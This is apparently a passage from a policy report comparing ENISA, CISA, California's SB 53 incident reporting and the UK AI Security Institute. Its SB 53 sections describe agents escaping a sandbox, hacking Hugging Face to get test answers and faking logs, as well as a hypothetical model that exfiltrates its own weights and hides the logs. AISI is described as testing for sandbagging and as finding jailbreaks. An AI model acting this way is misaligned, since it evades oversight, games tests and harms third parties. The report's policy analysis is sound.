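In December 2024 the same governments called for ENISA to have adequate resources and a bigger advisory role, but its recent budgets have not matched that. For 2024 it asked for 17.5 more posts and about €8 million, and received no posts and roughly €0.5 million. For 2025 it asked for six posts and got two. The EU did provide a separate €12 million for the reporting platform. In 2023 ENISA's board complained in writing to the commissioner responsible, and the agency's report for that year recorded low staff satisfaction, which the agency attributed mainly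 to stress and lack of time. The Commission has meanwhile set up its own cyber analysis centre, and the EU has opened a cybersecurity research centre in Bucharest. Both overlap with ENISA's work.

Legislators kept adding duties because they took the threat seriously, but they did not fund enough staff to carry them out, which is a different problem from capture or complacency. A government could likewise pass strict AI rules but leave the agency responsible for them with too few staff to read the reports.

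### The 2026 proposal

The Commission accepted much of this criticism in January 2026, when it proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it concedes that ENISA's tasks grew "without a comprehensive revision of its core responsibilities and resourcing". According to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the agency would receive an estimated €341 million over the seven years from 2028. That averages €49 million a year, 81.5 per cent more than its 2025 budget. ENISA would also issue early threat alerts and keep EU-wide records of threats and incidents, according to Jones Day's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience*. To reassure governments, the Commission states that ENISA will not replace their CSIRTs.

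The strictest part of the proposal concerns suppliers. The Commission wanted to designate foreign countries as cybersecurity risks, which could exclude companies with ties to them from essential infrastructure. Most people assumed the target was China. Mobile operators would have had 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks. In September, Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G* reported that governments wanted a more flexible deadline. By the end of November, they had reportedly dropped the country designations altogether because they feared Chinese trade retaliation, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

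Authorities could still ban equipment from individual companies, including Huawei, without the dropped clause on designating countries such as China. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, quotes no technical objection to the clause. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. More expertise at ENISA would probably not have kept the clause in, since governments dropped it for trade reasons.

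### ENISA and the AI Act

ENISA has only a minor role under the AI Act. It discussed the act with the Commission every month while legislators were negotiating it in 2023. The final text gives ENISA a permanent seat on a forum that offers technical advice to the Commission and to a board of national representatives. ENISA cannot test or block models. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and reports of serious AI incidents go to that office or to national authorities, not to ENISA.

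The Cyber Resilience Act gives ENISA a second, indirect connection to AI, because many AI products are software products. If attackers exploit a flaw in an AI assistant that the act covers, its maker must report the flaw. But if a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital through a flaw in its software, the maker of that software must report it. The final report has to include any available information about the attacker, but a software company will rarely know which model the attacker used, if any. ENISA could therefore receive many reports of AI-assisted attacks and still have little evidence about the models used.

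## The US cybersecurity agency CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security, does much of the work in the United States that ENISA and the national response teams share in Europe. CyberScoop put its budget at about $3 billion when President Trump returned to office in 2025. CISA had far more money and staff than ENISA but almost no power over private companies. Its experts contributed to two attempts by other agencies to impose cybersecurity rules, one on pipelines and one on water utilities. After the change of government in 2025, CISA lost about a third of its workforce.

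### A helper with few powers

Private companies own most American pipelines, power plants and telephone networks. CISA generally cannot order them to fix anything, but it offers them free help. A utility can ask CISA to scan its internet-facing systems every week and report any flaws. CISA also contacts organisations when researchers spot the early signs of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The victim may then have a few hours to remove the intruders before they lock any files.

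These services depend on companies being willing to tell CISA about their security problems. If CISA could punish a company that reported intruders in its network, the company's lawyers, already thinking about fines and lawsuits, might well advise it to keep quiet. A 2002 law therefore lets companies give the government information about their weaknesses on the condition that it stays out of public records and that regulators do not use it against them. Aviation has a similar arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's licence, so since 1976 it has had NASA collect pilots' confidential reports of mistakes and near misses.

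CISA inherited one true regulatory programme, which required about 3,200 facilities with dangerous chemicals to meet security standards. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme's legal authority expired. CISA's inspectors still had their expertise in chemical plants, but they could no longer require a plant to let them in.

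CISA can also issue "binding" directives to other federal civilian agencies, but it has little means of enforcing them. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reported on an audit by the department's inspector general. Of 102 agencies, 88 missed a June 2025 deadline to secure their cloud software, and 78 had still not finished in February 2026. Some had not enforced multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The audit counted an agency as failing if it missed any required setting, so the figures probably make federal security look worse than it was. But the inspector general concluded that CISA lacked the authority to make even other agencies of the same government comply on time.

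### Rules for pipelines

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down after a ransomware attack on its office computers. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. Colonial had put off a voluntary security review by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and it did not contact CISA after the attack. The FBI brought CISA in, and CISA's acting director later told a senator he did not think Colonial would have called otherwise. Separating CISA, which helps companies, from the agencies that regulate them is supposed to encourage companies to contact it after an attack.

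TSA, which screens airline passengers, has also been responsible for pipeline security since 2001. It had the power to regulate pipelines all that time but chose to publish voluntary guidelines instead. GAO reported in 2018 that staffing in TSA's pipeline branch had ranged from one to 14 people since 2010, for a national network of more than 2.7 million miles. TSA had no plan for recruiting people with the cybersecurity skills the work required.

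Less than three weeks after the shutdown, TSA issued its first binding pipeline directive. About 100 of the most important operators had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator available to officials at any time, and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of each company's network design. TSA had the legal power to impose these requirements, and CISA provided much of the knowledge behind them by advising TSA on the threats to pipelines and the technical countermeasures.

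Without CISA, TSA would have struggled to write the second directive in two months. Working that fast caused problems, and operators complained that some of the measures suited office computers better than the equipment that controls pumps and valves, where a badly timed software update can stop the flow of fuel. In 2022 TSA rewrote the directive to specify results and let companies propose how to achieve them. CISA had provided expertise in cybersecurity, but TSA still had to learn about pipelines from the companies. TSA proposed permanent regulations in November 2024.

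TSA had gone almost 20 years without using its power, so the attack probably explains why it acted at all. CISA's expertise better explains how soon the rules came and what they contained.

### The failed rule for water utilities

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried something similar for drinking water in March 2023. States already inspect public water systems regularly for problems with wells, pumps and treatment. EPA told states to check cybersecurity during the same inspections, and offered a checklist based on security goals that CISA had written for all kinds of infrastructure. EPA issued this instruction in a memorandum that reinterpreted existing regulations, which let it skip the public consultation that a new regulation requires.

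Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that EPA had created a new duty without following the required procedure. They also doubted that inspectors trained in pumps and water chemistry could judge computer networks, and worried about costs for small towns. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October before the court ruled on its legality.

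The next month, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA thought they had probably used the device's factory password, a weakness that even a basic inspection could have caught. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) describes how attackers were still disrupting water operations in July 2026, by changing passwords to disconnect the devices that control equipment.

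CISA supplied technical advice in both cases, so a lack of cybersecurity knowledge does not explain why EPA failed where TSA succeeded. TSA had a clear statutory power to issue emergency directives, whereas EPA relied on a doubtful reading of older rules. TSA's directives covered about 100 large companies that had just seen a competitor shut down, while EPA's memorandum covered roughly 150,000 water systems, many of them tiny, which state governments would have had to check. With only two cases, it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered most. But an AI agency with an excellent safety test would face the same legal obstacle as EPA if no statute clearly let anyone require developers to pass it.

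The lawsuit also shows that potential victims of attacks may oppose rules meant to protect them. Water utilities would have suffered most from a successful attack, but their associations sued to block the checks because their members would have had to pay for them. The larger association, the American Water Works Association, preferred to have an industry-led body write the rules under EPA's supervision, similar to the arrangement for electricity. Utilities might be more willing to support a rule that put the cost on AI developers.

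### The incident-reporting law

The government's ignorance of attacks became a political issue in December 2020. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software and used it to enter several federal agencies. The government learned of this only after FireEye, a private security company, discovered and disclosed that it had been a victim. No general law required infrastructure companies to tell the government about such a break-in. This gap in the law became more obvious five months later, when Colonial Pipeline did not tell CISA about its own break-in.

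In September 2021 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, asked senators to make incident reporting compulsory and to enforce it with fines. She thought subpoenas, which are legal demands for information, would be too slow. She fits the role of bureaucratic champion in the capacity-building argument, because she led a defensive agency and asked for the power to punish. Congress made reporting compulsory in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but chose subpoenas over fines. President Biden signed the act in March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

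SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the law to the SolarWinds and Colonial attacks and says fear of Russian cyberattacks added urgency. CISA's existence probably had more effect on the law's design. The Justice Department wanted companies to report to the FBI as well, but Congress made CISA the recipient, partly because companies already saw it as a helper. The law keeps part of the old bargain in that the government generally cannot use a company's report to punish that company, but it can use the reports to develop new cybersecurity rules. Few other American laws explicitly allow monitoring data to be used to develop future regulation.

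Easterly went further in a February 2023 speech, calling for legislation to stop software makers from using contracts to escape liability for insecure products. This is close to asking for restrictions on AI developers, because such a law would move responsibility from the victims of attacks to the makers of technology. Congress did not pass one. In May 2024 CISA announced a voluntary pledge to design safer products, which 68 companies initially signed.

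Under CIRCIA, companies will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA issues a final rule that defines who must report and what counts. Its proposed rule of April 2024 would have covered about 316,000 organisations and, by CISA's estimate, cost industry and government $2.6 billion over 11 years.

Companies objected to almost every part of CISA's incident reporting rule. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists complaints about which organisations the rule covered, which incidents they had to report, how quickly they had to file and which records they had to keep. Companies also complained that many of them had to report the same incident to other regulators. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a single incident at a utility can require reports to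 several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The complaint about duplicate reports has some merit, since a security team filling in several forms has less time to stop the attack.

CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. SC Media blames later delays on a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. In July 2026 CISA expected to finish by September. That month, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October. Wiley advised companies to request meetings there quickly because such reviews often take only a few weeks.

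The review was still under way on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA had just introduced a more detailed reporting form, but filling it in was still voluntary for most companies. The reporting duty had not begun more than four and a half years after Congress passed the law.

Industry lobbying, the loss of CISA staff and the shutdown may all have contributed to the delay. The draft final rule is not public, so nobody outside government can yet tell how much the companies' objections changed it. Regulatory capture would become a more plausible explanation if the rule exempts thousands of organisations that Congress meant to cover. A rule that mainly lets a company file one report for several regulators would instead show that the companies had raised a reasonable objection.

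### How quickly the capacity went

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the first part of the system to go. President Biden had created it by executive order in 2021 to investigate major attacks, much as federal investigators examine plane crashes. CISA managed it, and its members came from government and industry. In 2024 the board concluded that a series of avoidable mistakes by Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email. Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. A defensive institution had publicly traced a harm to a product's maker, as an AI incident investigator would need to do.

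On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. Congress had never put the board into law, so the acting secretary could end its work with a memorandum.

CISA did have a statute, and President Trump had been at odds with the agency for years. In 2020 he fired its first director, Christopher Krebs, for publicly rejecting claims that the presidential election had been stolen (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). CISA had also passed election officials' complaints about false posts to social media companies, which conservatives came to regard as censorship. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston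 and Smalley, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the White House still resented this, and that officials were planning to remove about 1,300 staff and contractors.

Nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, have resigned or lost their jobs since Trump returned to office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). They included members of the "red teams" that simulate attacks to find weaknesses. David Stern, the main force behind CISA's early warnings about ransomware, also left. The warning programme depended on his contacts with researchers and victims, so it would be hard to rebuild by hiring a replacement.

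This was political control rather than capture, because the companies CISA served did not ask for the cuts and the administration was publicly hostile to the agency. In April 2026 the administration proposed cutting about $707 million more from CISA's budget for the following year. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) reported that the cuts were aimed at work on elections, misinformation and relations with outside groups. Losing those relations is serious for an agency built on voluntary cooperation. In Carpenter's terms, CISA had a good reputation in its industry and among many legislators, but it had lost the trust of one party's leader because of its election work.

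### Whether its defenders prevented anything

CISA had defenders in Congress from the beginning, including some Republicans. CyberScoop's *House appropriators have reservations — or worse — about proposed CISA cuts* reported that in May 2025 the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee that writes the department's budget wanted more information about the proposed cuts, while Democrats attacked them outright. The next month the subcommittee approved a cut of $135 million instead of the $495 million the president wanted, according to CyberScoop's *House committee sets CISA budget cut at $135M, not Trump’s $495M*.

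Much of that resistance had faded by January 2026. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported that the agreed spending bill gave CISA $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than the year before. Lawmakers also directed CISA to maintain the workforce the bill funded, and Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) noted that this contrasted with the administration's approach. CISA's defenders in Congress had reduced the budget cut by roughly two-fifths, but many staff had already left, because the administration did not need a vote in Congress to dismiss probationary employees or encourage others to resign.

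The same thing may be happening to the 2027 budget. In June 2026 House Republicans proposed $2.4 billion for CISA, which Democrats described as a $250 million cut, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. That cut is about a third of the one the White House requested, but it would add to the previous year's reduction.

The administration has started to hire again. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans in March to hire more than 300 people. In late June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that CISA had about half the staff it needed and promised to fill about 600 jobs. By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). But the administration's budget request for 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more positions, so it is unclear whether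 the agency will grow or shrink.

In August, House Democrats then asked GAO for a full audit of the damage. GAO confirmed receiving their letter but had not decided whether to do the audit. They pointed out in the letter that little was known about how CISA had replaced the knowledge it lost. In September, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess whether it still had the people, training and certifications it needed. Starks (2026) notes in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that members of both parties had worried about the cuts, but that Republicans had approved some of the cuts. The audit and the bill could help CISA rebuild, but Democrats proposed them more than a year after the first dismissals.

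CISA's users gave it less political support than its record might suggest. Dozens of states warned that the cuts would hurt local cybersecurity, and industry leaders told a senator that CISA had become slower to respond. But companies that rely on CISA's free help have little reason to risk their political standing by defending it when the president dislikes the agency. Geller (2026), in *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress*, reports that Republicans in Congress also largely ignored CISA's troubles, partly to avoid angering or embarrassing the administration. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will be able to hold hearings from January.

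Popular leadership has not fully repaired the relationship. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, found support for Andersen among Republicans, Democrats and people in the industry, and a former official thought morale had improved. But the White House still had not nominated a permanent director in early November. Mark Montgomery, an outside expert, suspected that nobody there wanted to mention CISA to the president. He also thought a Senate-confirmed director would more easily win arguments with other agencies and the White House, so the vacancy leaves CISA without a strong advocate.

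### The part that AI-enabled attacks played

AI has given CISA's supporters a new argument, and it is a rare subject on which those in both parties make the same case. The Democrats' August letter cited recent federal warnings about threats to infrastructure. That same week, federal agencies had warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to exploit flaws in infrastructure. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, also mentioned AI when he praised Andersen, and Andersen told reporters that AI had changed the threat completely.

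The timing suggests that AI-enabled attacks strengthened the case for rebuilding CISA more than they created it. Andersen's hiring plan and Mullin's promise both came before the August warning, though earlier concern about AI may have influenced them. The gaps left by the layoffs were reason enough to hire. The July attacks on water systems are weak evidence of AI's effect, because GAO describes attackers changing passwords and does not attribute the disruption to AI.

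CISA's supporters want more defence. The August letter asked for an audit of the cuts, and the September bill would include the risks from AI in its review of CISA's workforce. In November, associations of infrastructure operators cited AI threats when they asked Congress to renew a law on sharing cybersecurity information for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). None of these proposals would restrict an AI developer. In an executive order of June 2026, the administration did give CISA a role in deciding which AI models warrant government scrutiny, though its own secretary considered the agency half-staffed.

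## AI incident reports to California's emergency agency

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. CISA's reporting rule, once it takes effect, will instead collect reports mainly from the victims of attacks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law is therefore a direct test of whether monitoring AI incidents leads to stricter AI rules.

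### What developers must report

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. In the first, someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury. In the second, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. In the third, a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception is the only kind that developers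 must report even when nobody has been harmed, so the theft of a model's weights would not count unless it led to death or injury.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

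A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send OES confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. OES and the state Attorney General may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law firm O'Melveny notes that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

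### Why the reports go to OES

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have created a state board for advanced models, required yearly outside audits and made companies keep a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of researchers for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

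The report probably did not lead legislators to choose OES. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2025 that SB 53 sought to implement the researchers' recommendations, the bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The version of 5 September named OES instead. The committee's list of the main changes that legislators had made to satisfy the bill's opponents did not include the new recipient.

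The change has two plausible explanations. OES already ran the state's cybersecurity centre and its threat assessment system, so its staff were used to handling confidential warnings. Sending reports to the Attorney General would also have required companies to report incidents to the official who could sue them. CISA's supporters defend its separation from regulators for the second reason, although California's separation is looser because OES can forward reports to other state agencies.

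Either way, OES's existing capacity is unlikely to have helped the bill pass. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) records that the amendments came too late for the bill's cost estimate to include OES, so legislators voted without an official estimate of OES's new costs. The committee's analysis lists advocacy groups, unions and the AI developer Anthropic as supporters. The cybersecurity centre may explain why legislators picked OES, but the law created the agency's role in AI safety, whereas the capacity-building argument requires capacity to come first and lead to regulation.

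### Two posts and a web portal

In early 2026 Newsom proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for OES to carry out SB 53. He also proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Justice Department, which the Attorney General runs, to do its part under the law. The same budget proposed three positions for OES to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. A Senate subcommittee left all these requests undecided in March.

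Two people can run a reporting system, but they would struggle to judge whether a model had deceived its developer. At least one specialist now works at OES, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study while at Oxford. But AI companies have hired from the same small pool of specialists. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write the study, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

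OES has also had trouble with a large technical project, a new emergency call system. When it first requested money for the system in 2018, it expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has since spent $457 million, and OES now expects to finish in 2030. Senate budget staff wrote that OES's earlier updates had left out or understated significant problems. This matters for SB 53 because legislators will depend on OES to tell them what companies have reported.

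Developers and members of the public submit reports through a secure portal run by the cybersecurity centre. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the portal, gives no count of the reports received. The first official figures should come in the first of the annual summaries that Cal OES must send the governor and legislature from 1 January 2027. Each summary must contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If only one or two companies have reported incidents, Cal OES may find it hard to describe the incidents without identifying the companies.

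### The Hugging Face attack

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they had been given. According to outside investigators cited by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack and some faked parts of their activity logs.

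On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had found the question less clear. Nobody had been injured, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills but, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. They were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, but they wrote before the investigators reported the faked logs, which make deception harder to dispute. They thought the remaining condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet because the attack did limited damage.

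Arnold and Llerena also object that the law makes a company establish how serious an incident was before it knows whether it must report it, although one purpose of reporting is to help officials find that out. An OES spokesperson responded to criticism of the law by saying that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A small office needs some way to keep out trivial reports, but this threshold also excludes important ones, such as a report of the first known attack of this kind. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

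### A hypothetical report

Suppose a large developer finds on 1 March 2027 that an unreleased model its engineers use to write code has copied its own weights to a rented server and edited the logs to hide this. The company deletes the copy, and nobody is harmed.

The category for stolen weights does not apply, because it requires a death or injury. The deception category might apply, because the model tampered with the company's monitoring when nobody was testing it for deception. The company still has to decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the company decides it does not, OES may never learn of the episode unless the company mentions it in a quarterly summary or somebody else reports it.

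If the company decides that the incident qualifies, its report is due by 16 March. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OES must review it. Officials would learn that a model had escaped and hidden what it did, but the company would not have to explain how the model got past the safeguards or whether anything similar had happened before. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers to get such answers.

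SB 53 does not let OES order the company to stop using the model. The Attorney General could seek a fine if the company reported late or broke its own published safety plan. OES could send the report to legislators straight away. Otherwise, legislators would probably first read about the incident ten months later, in the summary due in January 2028, with the company's name removed.

### Reports to New York and Brussels

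New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, would exclude many of the same events because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, it uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. But companies will have only 72 hours to report once the duty begins in January 2027. The act also creates a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has required financial companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017, and it regularly fines those that break its rules. Its staff may know no more about AI than those at OES, but they have experience supervising reluctant companies.

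The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to it without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and severe disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the code includes a model copying its own weights. A company that had signed the code would therefore have to report the hypothetical incident in Europe even if nobody was harmed.

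Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and fine companies that refuse. An incident report in the EU could therefore lead to an order, which cannot happen in California. But legislators in Brussels and New York, like those in California, created the capacity to handle AI incidents, either through the law itself or alongside it.

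### Proposals for shutdown powers

California may still end up with stricter rules. In August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). But in early September Newsom's office was still pointing to SB 53 when reporters asked about SB 1047, which he had vetoed. This looked like the danger in Olney's letter about the railway commission, that a weak law would satisfy the demand for a strong one.

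The reporting law satisfied demand for regulation only briefly. On 18 September, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told a state agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national experts and recommend changes to the law by mid-November. He asked the agency to consider a wider definition of reportable incidents and a "kill switch" for advanced models. Newsom announced the recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would have the state set safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors.

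These would be fully restrictive rules, and they came less than a year after incident reporting began, but OES data does not seem to have prompted them. The executive order cites AI agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, but it does not mention any reports to OES. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the companies involved, and outside investigators supplied many of the details. SB 1047 had also included audits and shutdown requirements before OES had any role in AI safety.

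SB 53 may have helped in an unintended way. Because the law named an agency to receive reports, legislators could summon an official and ask why the state had not received one. His answer exposed the gap in the law, and the governor asked, in his order, for a new definition that would cover the recent incidents. Expertise from another public body may also have helped. One of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations was Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former senior adviser to CAISI, the federal AI testing centre.

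Most of the recommendations would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, the month in which OES's first summary is due.

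## The UK AI Security Institute

California passed its reporting law before it had staff to read the reports, whereas the United Kingdom hired staff first. It has employed AI specialists since 2023, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced the binding law it promised in 2024 for the companies whose models these specialists test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is therefore a good test of whether public expertise leads to legislation. Staff at ENISA and CISA mostly know about attacks and their victims, whereas AISI's staff know how to judge a model and its safeguards, the expertise a licensing office would need.

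### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, he found only one full-time researcher on advanced AI in the department. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November, at the time of the Bletchley Park AI safety summit, it became the AI Safety Institute, which the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls the first government-backed body of its kind. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff.

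In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The OECD describes the new mandate as broader, but Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, called it clearer and more focused in *Our 2025 year in review*, which fits Kyle's instructions better. Kyle announced the change days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The institute continued to test for dangerous capabilities, so the new name probably improved its standing in Washington more than it changed the testers' work.

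The science and technology department's annual report (DSIT 2026) put AISI's technical staff at over 100. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff. CAISI had about $15 million, so AISI's budget was a little under $90 million a year. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the government did not say how much of it would go to AISI.

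The AI Security Institute's legal status has hardly changed since 2023. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, and no Act of Parliament gives it powers or protects its existence. Ministers could close it without a vote, as happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board in the United States.

### Testing, safeguards and resilience

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, many of them before release. Its researchers measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks or with dangerous work in biology and chemistry. They also check for early signs that a model could copy itself and for models that deliberately underperform during tests. In December 2025 the institute published its first capability trends, based on two years of results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest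 picture yet* presented them as hard numbers for a debate that had relied on speculation. A regulator could use these figures because they describe the models themselves.

The institute also tries to defeat the safeguards that developers put on their models. Beaumont reports that the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse in 2025 found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's refusals on many subjects. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models in 2026 each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Companies have little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in their own models, so these documents are better evidence of the institute's skill than its own annual reviews.

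Other parts of AISI's work are straightforward investments in resilience. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million in grants for research on how society can withstand harm from AI, and it has run crisis exercises for departments and national security agencies. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations resist and recover from cyber attacks, were working out how to respond to a major incident caused by AI agents. Officials expect such an incident to spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

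### The law that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Kyle had said that Labour would put the existing voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and make the companies release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, published a year later. Many people expected a bill in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that ministers pulled it at the last minute without saying why. The speech said only that the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation.

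In November 2024 Kyle said the law would come within a year. He planned to make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a public body at arm's length from ministers. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and that they worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June Kyle wanted a larger bill that would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI, which delayed the legislation until the next parliamentary session, in 2026. He left the job that September.

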